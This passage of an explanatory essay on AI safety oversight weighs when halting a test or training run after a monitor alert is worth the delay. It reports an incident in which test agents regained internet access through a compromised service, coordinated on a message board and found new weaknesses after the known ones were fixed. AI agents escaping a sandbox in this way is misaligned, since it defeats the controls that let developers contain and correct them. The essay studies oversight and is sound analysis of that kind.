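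The figures are invented, so the real threshold could be higher or lower. Stopping one test probably loses much less time than stopping the training of several models, which would make it worthwhile for rarer threats. The calculation also includes only the developer's lost time. Hugging Face had no say in whether the test continued, and if its losses are included, stopping is worthwhile at an even lower rate.

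But a stop doesn't always prevent an incident. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and agents regained internet access the next day. The staff leading the response had not realised how important the message board was. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents found others. A longer stop might have worked better if someone had used the time to read the agents' messages. If a stop prevents only half of incidents, it is worthwhile in the earlier example only if at least two in seven alerts would otherwise lead to an incident.

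The same reasoning may explain why outside approval did so little to improve stability in DORA's data. A committee that reads a one-page summary once a week delays every change but has little chance of finding a fault. A review is more likely to be worth the delay if the reviewers can see what the system has done and have the authority to stop it.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had stopped the test in June, or if it had not paused training in August. If it had stopped the test, the agents might have escaped during a later one with a more capable model, in which case the July incident may have prevented a worse one by prompting the company to improve its safeguards. The two-week pause in August might have prevented a second attack, or it might have made no difference to safety and only delayed useful research.

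Replaying old records with new safeguards can show whether a monitor would have raised an alarm at a certain moment, but not what staff would have done or how the agents would have reacted once some of them had been stopped. Comparing OpenAI with a developer that didn't pause wouldn't settle the matter either, because the two would also differ in their models, tests and security.

Developers could more easily judge whether delays were worthwhile if they recorded the reason for each one, how long it lasted and what the reviewers found. Suppose a company recorded 40 reviews of three days each, four of which found a serious fault. It would have spent 30 days of review per serious fault, which it could compare with the cost of a typical failure. The comparison would be rough, because some of the faults might never have caused harm.

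For minor releases, a company could test outside approval by choosing at random which changes need it and comparing the failure rates. This would avoid the main weakness in DORA's correlations. If outside approval cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%, the company would need about 430 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues studied produced thousands of pull requests a month and could have finished such a test quickly. A developer that releases only a few major models a year can't run such a test on the releases that could cause the most harm.
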